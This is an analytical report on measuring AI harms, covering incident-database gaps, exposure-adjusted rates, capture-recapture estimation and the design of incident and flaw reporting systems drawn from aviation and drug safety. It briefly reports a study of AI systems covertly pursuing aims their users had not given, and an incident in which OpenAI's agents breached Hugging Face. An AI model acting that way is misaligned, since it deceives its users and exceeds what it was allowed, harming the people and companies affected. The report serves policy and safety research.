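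Delays distort the most recent figures in the opposite direction. In cases where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both the date a harm began and the date a database listed for it, the median gap was 117 days, and in a quarter of cases it exceeded 485 days. The count of harms that began last spring will keep growing for more than a year, so comparing it with the count for the spring before will make AI look safer than it was.

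### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues identify four problems with raw counts and suggest a way to deal with each.

Because the databases use different definitions, the researchers require the analyst to first write a question in a fixed form that states who is at risk, what gives the harm an opportunity to occur, which event to count and over what period. For the medical chatbot, the question might be "How many American adults who ask a chatbot about a medicine take a harmful dose that it recommended, per calendar year?"

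A count also doesn't show whether a system is more dangerous or just more widely used. Analysts should therefore separately estimate harm and exposure (the number of uses, users or hours over which harm could have occurred), then see which is growing faster.

Another mistake is to read missing data as an absence of harm. To avoid it, the analyst grades the evidence, ranking direct measurement first, a combination of partial sources second and expert judgement third. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or experts cannot agree, the analyst should decline to give an answer. Incident databases supply only a minimum, because the true harm cannot be lower than what somebody has already recorded.

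The last problem is that absolute numbers are very sensitive to under-reporting. Comparing two periods can help, because a steady bias cancels out. If 0.4% of injuries reach the record in both years, twice as many entries means twice as many injuries, even if the analyst doesn't know the reporting rate. This is the least convincing of the four remedies, because press interest in AI has varied a lot.

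The two trends together place each question in one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

In their main worked example, Mengesha and colleagues asked how often Americans who sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm got a response that encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them.

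They first estimated exposure. From ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot traffic and the share of its users in the United States, they calculated that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then applied a figure OpenAI had published for ChatGPT, assuming that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

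To estimate harm, they used OpenAI's own tests of how its models handled difficult conversations of this kind. They inferred from these tests that about 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying these rates month by month gave estimates of 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. This counts as "mitigating" even though there were 1.6 million more bad responses than the year before. To allow for error, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and simulated the result many times. "Mitigating" received 59% of the weight, "escalating" 10%, and "unclassifiable" 32%.

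Those percentages probably suggest more than the data can show, and the direction of the trend is more credible than its size. The same 0.15% was applied to every month and every company's product, so the growth in exposure reflects only growth in the number of users. The entire improvement comes from OpenAI's grading of its own models. If rival chatbots did not improve at the same pace, the decline was smaller than it looks. OpenAI's tests also used challenging conversations, on which models would be expected to do worse than usual, so the estimate of millions of bad responses could be much too high.

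The method is more persuasive when the data are better. Operators of driverless cars in the United States must report certain crashes to a regulator. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports nearly doubled, but the rate per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. In a weaker data set on cyberattacks, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and the researchers could not tell whether AI was making such attacks more or less successful.

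### What the news leaves out

To measure what a database misses, a researcher needs something to compare it with. Nobody has a complete list of AI harms, so coverage studies have used substitutes, each of which shows a different gap.

Recorded incidents often lack detail about their causes. *From Incidents to Insights* analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025 and their 4,743 reports, nearly all from the media. The number of reports per incident ranged from one to 58. The researchers cite an earlier study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. That study used official investigations as well as press coverage, and identified 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the company's culture. Most entries have no such investigation behind them, and an engineer can rarely learn from a news story about a wrong dose why the model produced it.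 The researchers conclude that the database is more useful for studying how companies and the public react to failures than for preventing more of them.

Slow and private harms are another gap in the record. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They classified each incident by a single main harm to the child. Sexualised images and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, about a third of the total. Fourteen types of individual harm in their codebook, including desensitisation, stigmatisation and impersonation, had no cases.

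Gradual harms such as desensitisation seldom make the news, so a lack of reported cases doesn't show that AI never desensitises children. A girl whose classmates faked a nude image of her may also have been stigmatised, but the coding rule allowed the researchers to record only one harm to her. They also point out that every case reached them through a journalist, lawyer, regulator or other adult, and none in a child's own words.

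Some harms are in a database but hard to find. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for harm to workers in two databases. The OECD's monitor had a "workers" label, which returned 600 American incidents from January 2023 to August 2024. The monitor marked 35% of these as future threats, compared with 25% of its entries overall. The AI Incident Database had no such label, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the results and judged 57 to be about labour. All six results for "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 for "compensation" were.

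The 600 and the 57 measure different things, since the periods, countries and definitions differ. But a minister who asked how often AI harms workers could get either answer, depending on which database her staff consulted. Ledford also suspects that reliance on news exaggerates the share of harm that occurs in entertainment. The Hollywood strikes over AI received heavy coverage, but newspapers are unlikely to report that an algorithm cut a warehouse worker's shifts.

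The largest comparison, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), used the risks that developers themselves warn about. The researchers downloaded about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Only 14% of these cards, which are short documents describing a model, had a section on risks. In 52,983 of those 64,116 sections, the developer had left the website's template unfilled. The researchers used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the rest, then compared these with risks from academic papers and with 869 recorded incidents.

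| Type of risk | Developers' warnings | Academic risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Rao and colleagues see the first row as a blind spot among developers. That seems fair, since a fraud can be recorded only after it happens. The last two rows are harder to interpret. Academics may worry too much about overreliance and social harm, or the database may miss most cases of both, and the comparison cannot show which. Each column adds to 100%, so more deepfake scams would reduce every other harm's share of recorded incidents even if no other harm became less common.

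Companies' securities filings could provide a record that does not depend on journalists, but they leave out many types of incident. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched with filings, half were of a type that the company mentioned neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The uncovered share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in early 2026, mainly because companies began to include general warnings about AI after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers searched the filings only for incidents already in the databases, so they could not discover any that the databases had missed.

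### Estimating the unseen from two lists

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists can catch some, mark them, release them and catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the lake's fish they caught the first time. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, with lists of patients.

Suppose one database contains 400 incidents, another contains 300, and 120 appear in both. The first database contains 120 of the second's 300 incidents, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 400 ÷ 0.4 = 1,000. In general, the estimate is the product of the two databases' sizes divided by the overlap, here 400 × 300 ÷ 120. The two databases contain 580 different incidents between them, so by this estimate 420 are missing from both.

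The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other, and that every incident is equally likely to be found. AI incident databases violate both assumptions because they draw on the same newspapers.

Suppose newspapers covered 1,000 incidents in a year, of which 200 were famous and 800 were obscure. The first database found 80% of the famous incidents and 30% of the obscure ones, and the second found 70% and 20%. The lists would again have 400 and 300 entries, but they would share 160 of them (112 famous and 48 obscure). The estimate would be 400 × 300 ÷ 160 = 750, a quarter below the true total.

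An analyst who could tell famous incidents from obscure ones could fix this by estimating each group separately. The famous group gives 160 × 140 ÷ 112 = 200 and the obscure group 240 × 160 ÷ 48 = 800, which adds up to the correct 1,000. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) takes a similar approach to deaths at sea. It divides incidents into groups, notes which reporting systems recorded each incident, and estimates the number of unseen incidents and deaths in each group.

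No way of grouping incidents can account for those that newspapers never covered. If there were another 9,000 of those, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 1,000. The method would have correctly estimated the number of publicised incidents, which is much less useful than the total.

Matching errors push the estimate the other way. If the analyst missed 20 of the 120 matches because the headlines differed, the overlap would fall to 100 and the estimate would rise to 1,200. This is a real danger when a monitor can split one story into several entries.

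Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of AI incidents. The nearest attempt is Theodoro's (2026) *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, which used incomplete computer logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of them. In the main test, the two systems that carried the logs failed at the same moment, as real ones might. With those logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 usable runs. Adding a different kind of evidence, a record of what the agent had changed by the end, raised this to 269. Theodoro also found in simulations that the method could fail badly while the interval stayed almost as narrow as before, so an analyst would have had no warning.

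A third database of AI incidents drawn from the news would tend to miss the same incidents as the first two, because all three depend on journalists hearing about them. A hospital's poisoning records would be a more independent source, since they can include patients no journalist has heard of.

### Sources that do not depend on the news

Companies can count signs of harm that outsiders can't see. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users that December, which would make this more than a million people a week. OpenAI put the share of users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%.

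The 0.15% is better understood as a measure of exposure, the number of people to whom a bad answer could do great damage, than as a measure of harm caused by AI. Many of these people would have been in crisis without a chatbot, and the figure includes a man whom ChatGPT persuaded to ring a helpline as well as one whom it encouraged. To measure harm, OpenAI would have to report how ChatGPT answered in a random sample of these conversations and, where possible, what happened to the person afterwards. The figure may also be too low, since it includes only explicit signs, and OpenAI cautions that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can change the result considerably.

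Victim surveys ask a random sample of people whether something has happened to them, so they include cases that were never reported. American surveys from 2005 to 2017, cited by Mengesha and colleagues, suggest that only 4.8% of consumer fraud victims, or about one in 21, complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation. The FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI in 2025, which at that rate would imply roughly 92,000 victims. The AI Incident Database had 21 matching entries for the year.

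The 92,000 figure is a rough guess. People who lose their savings are more likely to complain than people who pay $40 for a fake handbag, so 21 may be too high a multiplier for investment fraud. But many victims never realise that the man in the video was a deepfake, which makes 4,400 too low a starting point.

Surveys work less well for rarer harms. If 20 million people use the medical chatbot and it injures 5,200 of them a year, a survey of 10,000 users would include two or three of the injured. Surveys are more useful for measuring exposure. A December 2025 survey found that 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share a year earlier.

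Social media is another source of reports that doesn't depend on journalists. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched posts for signs that AI systems were covertly pursuing aims their users had not given them, and found 895 reports that scored high enough to keep. To avoid counting one event twice, the researchers merged similar posts about the same product and the same type of action within 60 days. This is reasonable for a viral story, but it can undercount a foreseeable harm that keeps happening. If a hundred people were poisoned in the same month after following the same chatbot's advice, they would write similar posts, and software could easily treat many of them as duplicates.

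AI products that count as medical devices have their own reporting system. *More than Algorithms* (David Lyell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reports about devices using machine learning that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2015 and October 2021. Patients were harmed in 16% of them, and another 66% described a hazard that could have harmed someone. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of the events. Mistakes in using a device made up only 7%, but they were about four times as likely to cause harm as the other events.

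These reports reveal much more about causes than a newspaper usually can. They cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because they do not include how many scans the devices read without trouble. Failures that someone can see, such as an unreadable image, are also more likely to be reported. When both the software and the radiologist miss a tumour, there may be nothing to report until the patient falls ill, and perhaps not even then. The reporting system mostly does not cover general chatbots, even when people use them for medical advice.

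### The comparison with drug reactions

Under-reporting has been measured most thoroughly in drug safety. Doctors in many countries can report suspected side effects to a regulator. To check how many they report, researchers follow a group of patients closely or read their notes, count every reaction they find, and see how many had been reported to the regulator. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Under-reporting was not reliably lower for serious reactions. The median for these fell to 80% in five studies of general practice but stayed at 95% in five hospital studies.

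The 94% from the drug studies is a poor basis for estimating the total number of AI incidents. If the 9,001 recorded incidents were the other 6%, the total would be about 150,000. But the drug studies measured reports from doctors who had a form, a regulator to send it to and some training in what to look for, while most AI incidents enter a database only if a journalist writes about them. The share recorded could be far below 6% for wrong doses and far above it for fatal driverless-car crashes.

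Drugs are also easier to study than chatbots. Researchers can estimate exposure from pharmacy sales, and a tablet bought in March is the same as one bought in June. A developer may update a chatbot several times between those months, and two people who ask it the same question may get different answers.

The design of the drug studies would apply to AI harms better than their result would. For a year, a group of hospitals could ask every poisoning patient where they got the idea for the dose, ask to see the conversation if it came from a chatbot, and search the incident databases for each chatbot case. If they confirmed 300 such cases and found none of them in any database, the rule of three would put the recorded share below 1%, at least for poisonings serious enough to need a hospital.

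## Choices in designing a reporting system

A hospital study could show how many poisonings the databases miss, but it would come too late to prevent them. A reporting system collects cases as they happen, so somebody can fix the fault that caused them. Its design affects how many unlikely harms it records.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries and broke the design into seven choices: the system's purpose, who sends and receives reports, whether it covers safety, security or rights, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report is made. They discuss reporting speed as part of the choice about compulsory reporting.

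### Two systems in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's never heard about it. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began operating in April 1976, according to its NASA newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

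Anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, can report a safety problem to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), whether or not it caused harm. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how NASA protects reporters. The reporter's name is on a strip of the form, and NASA stamps that strip and returns it without keeping a copy. NASA also deletes anything in the report that could identify the people involved.

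The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents. Under the federal rules, published online in the eCFR as *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, an aircraft's operator must notify the board immediately if anyone dies or is seriously injured, or if the aircraft is substantially damaged.

| Choice | ASRS | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
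| Purpose | Learning about hazards | Finding the causes of accidents |
| Who reports | Anyone, but mostly aviation workers | The aircraft's operator |
| Which events | Safety problems and near misses | Accidents and a list of serious incidents |
| Compulsory? | No | Yes |
| Reporter's identity | NASA removes it | The board knows it |
| How fast | Within 10 days, to qualify for protection from penalties | Immediately, with a written report on an accident within 10 days |
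| Afterwards | Safety alerts, published findings and a public database | Investigation |

### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. An engineer will describe her own mistake more freely to someone who can't punish her, but a regulator that wants to fine a company has to know which company to fine. Wei and Heim suggest that a government pursuing both goals may need separate systems.

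Learning from reports is especially important for unlikely harms, because the first sign of one is often minor. A support worker at the chatbot company might read a complaint from a customer who was given an odd dose by the chatbot but never took it. Nobody was hurt, so she has little reason to report it if a colleague could be fired as a result.

The choice of recipient affects how safe people feel reporting. The FAA tried to run a programme like ASRS itself for about a year, without result. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, then took over. Regulators can also have a motive not to look too hard for problems, since many reports may suggest they have been doing a bad job.

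Having a neutral body receive the reports is not enough. The US railway regulator copied ASRS and had NASA run its version, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, and the industry has almost no trade unions, which help run another of aviation's reporting programmes. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to want safe aircraft, because they are on board.

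### Who sends the reports

The patient who took the wrong dose is most likely to complain to the company whose app he used. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers reported product problems to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency 10%. If a small company built the app on another developer's model and keeps the complaint to itself, neither that developer nor the regulator will hear of it.

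*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes opening three reporting routes at once. Companies would have to report certain incidents, other individuals and groups could report voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have an easy channel of their own. All three routes would collect a standard set of basic information, which each agency could adapt to its own field. Reports from the developer, the doctor and the family could then together supply the connection that each of them lacks.

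Aviation offers some evidence that combining several reporting sources works. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's records, which draw on one main source and at least ten others. By comparison, doctors report only about 6% of drug reactions. But a collision with a bird is much easier to recognise than a chatbot's part in a poisoning, so a similar system would probably record a smaller share of AI harms.

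More channels also mean more duplicates, and staff have to work out when several reports describe the same injury. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. CSET hopes to avoid this with its common standard. Another remedy is a single point of contact, such as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious boats and forwards each to the right agency.

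A single point of contact would also help people who cannot tell whether they have a safety, security or rights problem. Wei and Heim found that most systems do not accept both safety and rights incidents. If a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in English, that is arguably both, and a patient shouldn't have to classify the problem before reporting it.

If an AI agent causes damage, the victim may not know whose agent it was. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), makes seven recommendations, including requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.

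### Near misses and noise

A system that accepts reports of near misses will usually reveal a fault sooner than one that accepts only reports of injuries. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, or between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. The gap between those figures shows how much the ratio depends on what people count and bother to report.

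Serious accidents are often too rare to show quickly whether safety is improving, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). The world had eight fatal airline accidents in 2025 and seven in 2024, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Witnesses to near misses also give better accounts than witnesses to accidents. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* notes that accident investigators often have to reason backwards from incomplete facts, and that survivors may fear the consequences of admitting a mistake.

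GovAI therefore recommends that compulsory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing or use inside the company. Dixon and Frase have since argued for compulsory reporting of near misses and all incidents, however minor. The main objection, which Sidhu and colleagues note, is that this would burden companies and authorities, especially if somebody has to read every report.

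At 300 near misses per injury, the medical chatbot's 100 injuries a week would come with 30,000 near misses. If each took five minutes to read, a regulator would need more than 60 full-time staff for this one product. NASA has a milder version of the problem. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and an average of 11,000 a month in 2025, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025). NASA screens the reports for urgent hazards, but fewer than 20% enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

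A regulator could read a random sample instead. In a sample of 1,000 from the 30,000, a fault that caused 2% of the near misses would appear about 20 times, which is enough to notice. A fault that caused only 30 near misses a week would appear about once, and the regulator might well dismiss it as an oddity.

A precise threshold further reduces the number of unimportant reports. The NTSB's list of serious incidents includes some precisely described near misses. For example, an airline must report landing on a taxiway, or an alarm that forces a pilot to turn away from a substantial risk of collision. An equivalent rule for chatbots might cover "any recommended dose more than twice the maximum in a standard drug reference". The developer's software could search for such answers without waiting for complaints. This works only for foreseen harms, so the system would still need a voluntary channel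 for reporting unforeseen ones.

Thresholds based on the severity of a single event work better for plane crashes than for harms from chatbots. In aviation, one test for a serious injury is a hospital stay of more than 48 hours. An AI rule that used only that test would not count a patient discharged after a day and a half, or thousands of others with the same injury. A rule could instead add up injuries from the same fault and require a report after, say, the tenth minor poisoning.

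### Compulsory reports and loopholes

A company that expects to lose more by disclosing incidents than by concealing them will not report much voluntarily. A legal duty to report can fill a database that would otherwise be nearly empty. According to an analysis that Wei and Heim cite, device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database, because the law requires them to.

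Companies can also exploit the wording of a duty. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data theft, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the hackers had also taken the encryption key. When the road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on safety defects it wanted, car manufacturers denied that problems were defects or were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the problem it had denied. A chatbot company with a duty to report "malfunctions" could similarly argue that a wrong dose is a known limitation of the product.

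Some proposals rely on companies' willingness to report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) recommends a government hub for voluntary reports of serious risks and harms. This would be easier to set up than a legal duty to report, but it gives a company with something to hide little new reason to come forward. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. However, a regulator judging good faith can't see what a company has left out.

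### Confidentiality

Fear of reprisals is a major reason people do not report, and it can persist even when a form is anonymous. Complete anonymity also prevents staff from contacting the reporter with questions, such as which version of the app they were using. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) therefore keeps the reporter's name just long enough for its staff to ask questions.

Confidentiality limits what outsiders can learn. According to the FAA, the public ASRS database omitted aircraft make and model until 1995. A researcher who suspected a fault in one model could not have used the database to check.

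Hiding product names would do even more damage in AI, where one fault can affect everybody who uses the same version. If a public database listed 60 wrong doses from three unnamed chatbots, and 50 came from the same one, patients choosing between the three would not know which to worry about, although the staff running the database would.

When the reporter is an employee or a patient, the database can hide the person's name and still publish the product's. This does not work when the reporter is the developer, because naming the product identifies the company. A regulator could keep such a report private for 90 days and then publish it, or regularly publish the number of reports for each product. Either would probably make some companies less candid, but if the product's name stayed secret permanently, the public could not see when the same product was reported repeatedly.

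### Protection from penalties

A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days does not pay a fine or lose their licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or events that reveal incompetence. It also does not cover anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

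Promising protection to those who report could excuse negligence. The exclusions mostly prevent this for pilots, but a company with a foreseeable, recurring fault is a harder case. If every report brought protection, a developer could report the same dosing error 300 times without ever being penalised, even though the error would by then hardly be inadvertent. A safe harbour for companies could cover the first report of a fault and lapse if the company did not fix it within, say, 30 days.

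Designers of a reporting system also have to choose whose claims to limit. The ASRS waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties. IAPS proposes protecting companies from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours for early and candid reports. If such a rule stopped patients from suing over their injuries, they would lose possible compensation so that companies would report. A narrower rule would keep the company's report out of court but let patients use their own conversations and medical records as evidence.

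Even the narrow version might help. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if their reports were protected from legal discovery. A company would still have to consider that reporting an incident could lose it customers.

### Reporting before the facts are in

A developer that waits until it understands a fault will write a more accurate report, but the fault will go on hurting people. If the fault causes 100 injuries a week, it will cause 400 more during a four-week investigation, some of which a warning might have prevented.

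Early reports are often wrong. On the first day, the developer may know only that a man took ten times the right dose, and may assume that he misread the AI's answer. Two weeks later, its engineers may discover that an update had confused two units. If the database keeps only the first report, it will wrongly list the cause as user error.

The NTSB's immediate notice requires only basic facts, such as the time, the place and the number of people hurt, so far as the operator knows them. The reporting template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu and colleagues, July 2026) takes a similar approach. It links initial, follow-up and final reports with an ID number, and the person reporting marks dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. Researchers can then tell a measurement from a guess. The method fails if companies never send the follow-up, so the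 regulator would have to press them for it.

The rule must also define when the reporting period starts. A pilot's ten days run from the violation or from the date when he knew, or should have known, about it. The words "should have known" would be useful in an AI rule, because if the period started only when a company actually knew of a harm, the company would have an incentive to leave complaints unread.

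Evidence can disappear before investigators see it. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage, recordings and internal documents until the NTSB takes or releases them, and GovAI recommends specifying which data frontier developers must keep. If a model gave someone the wrong dose for a drug, this data might include the conversation, the model version and any decision by a safety filter. But a log detailed enough for an investigator also contains a lot about people's illnesses. A developer could keep only the conversations that a user or a filter flagged, which would protect privacy but lose evidence of harms that nobody noticed at the time.

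### Investigating and sharing

A report describes what somebody saw, which may not be what happened. Nobody investigates ASRS reports, apart from urgent alerts. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. The FAA considers the reports very effective for spotting hazards, but warns against using them to measure trends or how common each kind of problem is.

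Someone has to investigate an incident to find its causes. The NTSB has no regulatory power, and it lets outside experts and interested parties take part, which Wei and Heim believe makes companies more willing to cooperate. CSET recommends a similar independent agency for AI. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Under its proposal, developers would also have to plan how to fix the failures, somebody would check that they had fixed them, and the lessons would be shared with the whole industry. Kara points to the recent breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, where a voluntary investigation produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because its scope was limited.

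An investigator of AI incidents would need skilled staff and access to models and logs that companies guard closely. Sharing an account of how an agent broke into a company might help the next attacker, but sharing the cause of a dosing error carries little such risk. The phrase "sufficiently serious" is a bigger problem for reporting foreseeable harms, because it might cover a single near miss by an agent but not 5,200 scattered poisonings.

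### Flaws that outsiders find

Someone may find a flaw before anyone reports an injury. For example, a pharmacist trying the chatbot at home might discover that it confuses milligrams with micrograms for one heart drug. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people who find flaws usually either email the developer and never hear what became of the report, or shame the company on social media. Neither ensures that anyone fixes the flaw.

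Longpre and Appel (2025) describe a better procedure in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, drawn from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper they co-wrote. The pharmacist would fill in a standard flaw report, stating which system she used and when, how to reproduce the error, and which of the company's policies it violates. She would also state how often the bad answer appeared when she asked relevant questions. Incident reports rarely include this frequency, because a patient normally sees the answer only once.

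Her report would go to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including other developers, since similar models often share flaws. The public would see it after a delay. Software security has long used this approach, called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it and gives them time before publishing.

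Delaying disclosure makes sense for a prompt that gets a model to give weapon instructions. But if a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a heart drug, patients would benefit from hearing about it immediately. It is also harder to tell when a developer has finished fixing a model than when a security hole is closed. Engineers can usually patch the hole, but a model that gave the wrong dose once in 1,000 answers may still give it once in 50,000 after retraining.

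The pharmacist also takes a legal risk, because many companies' terms of service ban reverse engineering or automated data collection, and a broad reading of those bans could cover her tests. Longpre and Appel want companies to promise not to take legal action against testers unless there is evidence that they broke the company's research rules. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* argues that testers also need a technical safe harbour, meaning protection against losing access, because a company that makes this legal promise can still close a tester's account. Both protections exclude people who ignore the rules, but the company normally writes those rules, so it could still forbid an inconvenient test.

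Some AI companies have adopted parts of a reporting system. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published policies of 11 AI developers and found that eight clearly offered bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws, and six clearly described channels for reporting problems. Several of these schemes focus on security. Microsoft pays for reports of significant security issues, and NVIDIA's programme accepts security vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether either company would treat a wrong dose given by an AI system as a security issue. Longpre and Appel had already criticised bounties in 2025 for being too narrow.

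Developers have also agreed to share some information with each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, whose signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities that could affect national security or public safety, such as the ability to help with biological weapons. It is unclear how the companies use the agreement in practice, and it probably would not cover a dosing error.

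### What a report must contain to give a rate

A regulator has to divide reports by exposure to get a rate. Airlines can do this because they count their flights. According to InTravel Report (2026), which reproduces International Air Transport Association figures, there were 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Accidents were 16% above their five-year average of 44, mostly because there were more flights, while the rate was only 4% above its five-year average of 1.27.

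To calculate a rate of harm for the chatbot, a regulator needs the date of each event, the product and version, the number of people harmed and a way to recognise duplicates. It also needs to know how much people used that version over the same period.

The OECD has proposed a common form for use around the world. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) began with 88 possible items from four existing frameworks and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how AI was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The table compares the OECD's form with the template by Sidhu and colleagues.

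| Needed for a rate | OECD framework | Template by Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | Optional | Required, though "unknown" is allowed |
| Product and version | Optional | Required |
| Number of people harmed | Optional | Optional |
| Means of spotting duplicates | No dedicated field | An ID links the reports in one series |
| Total uses or users | No field | No field |

Someone could complete every mandatory item on the OECD's form without naming the product or saying when the harm occurred. Perset and colleagues kept the mandatory list short to make reporting easier, and they expect some authorities to require more. The short list is reasonable for a patient but too lenient for a developer, which knows exactly which version it was running. The template by Sidhu and colleagues is too demanding. It requires the model's version, which a patient may have no way of finding,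 and the reporter's full name, which some employees will not want to give.

Neither form has a field for exposure. The closest item is the OECD's optional "breadth of deployment", which ranges from a pilot project to widespread use across sectors or countries. But a chatbot available in 50 countries could have ten thousand users or a billion.

Most people who report an incident don't know the total number of uses, so adding a box for it to the form would not produce reliable incident rates. Between 2001 and 2004, a NASA survey asked more than 29,000 pilots how many hours and flights they had flown and how many incidents they had seen. The National Academies found many of the answers to both kinds of question implausible and concluded that nobody should use the data to measure rates or trends (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*).

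A regulator could require developers to submit monthly usage totals from their logs for each version, whether or not anything had gone wrong, with separate figures for sensitive uses such as questions about medicines. Suppose the regulator received 40 reports of wrong doses in March, when people had 40 million conversations about medicines, and 120 in April, when they had 80 million. Reports tripled, but the rate rose only from 1 to 1.5 per million conversations.

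A regulator could learn more from separate figures for each version. Suppose 60 of April's reports came from 60 million conversations with the old version and 60 came from 20 million with a new one. The old version's rate stayed at 1 report per million conversations, while the new version's was 3 per million. The comparison is fair if users of the two versions are equally likely to report. The regulator could then ask the developer to withdraw the new version, a request the total alone could not have justified.

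Exposure data would also make flaw reports more useful. The regulator could multiply a tester's failure rate by the developer's usage figures to estimate the number of dangerous answers before any patient reported an injury.

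## Reporting rules in force and what they leave out

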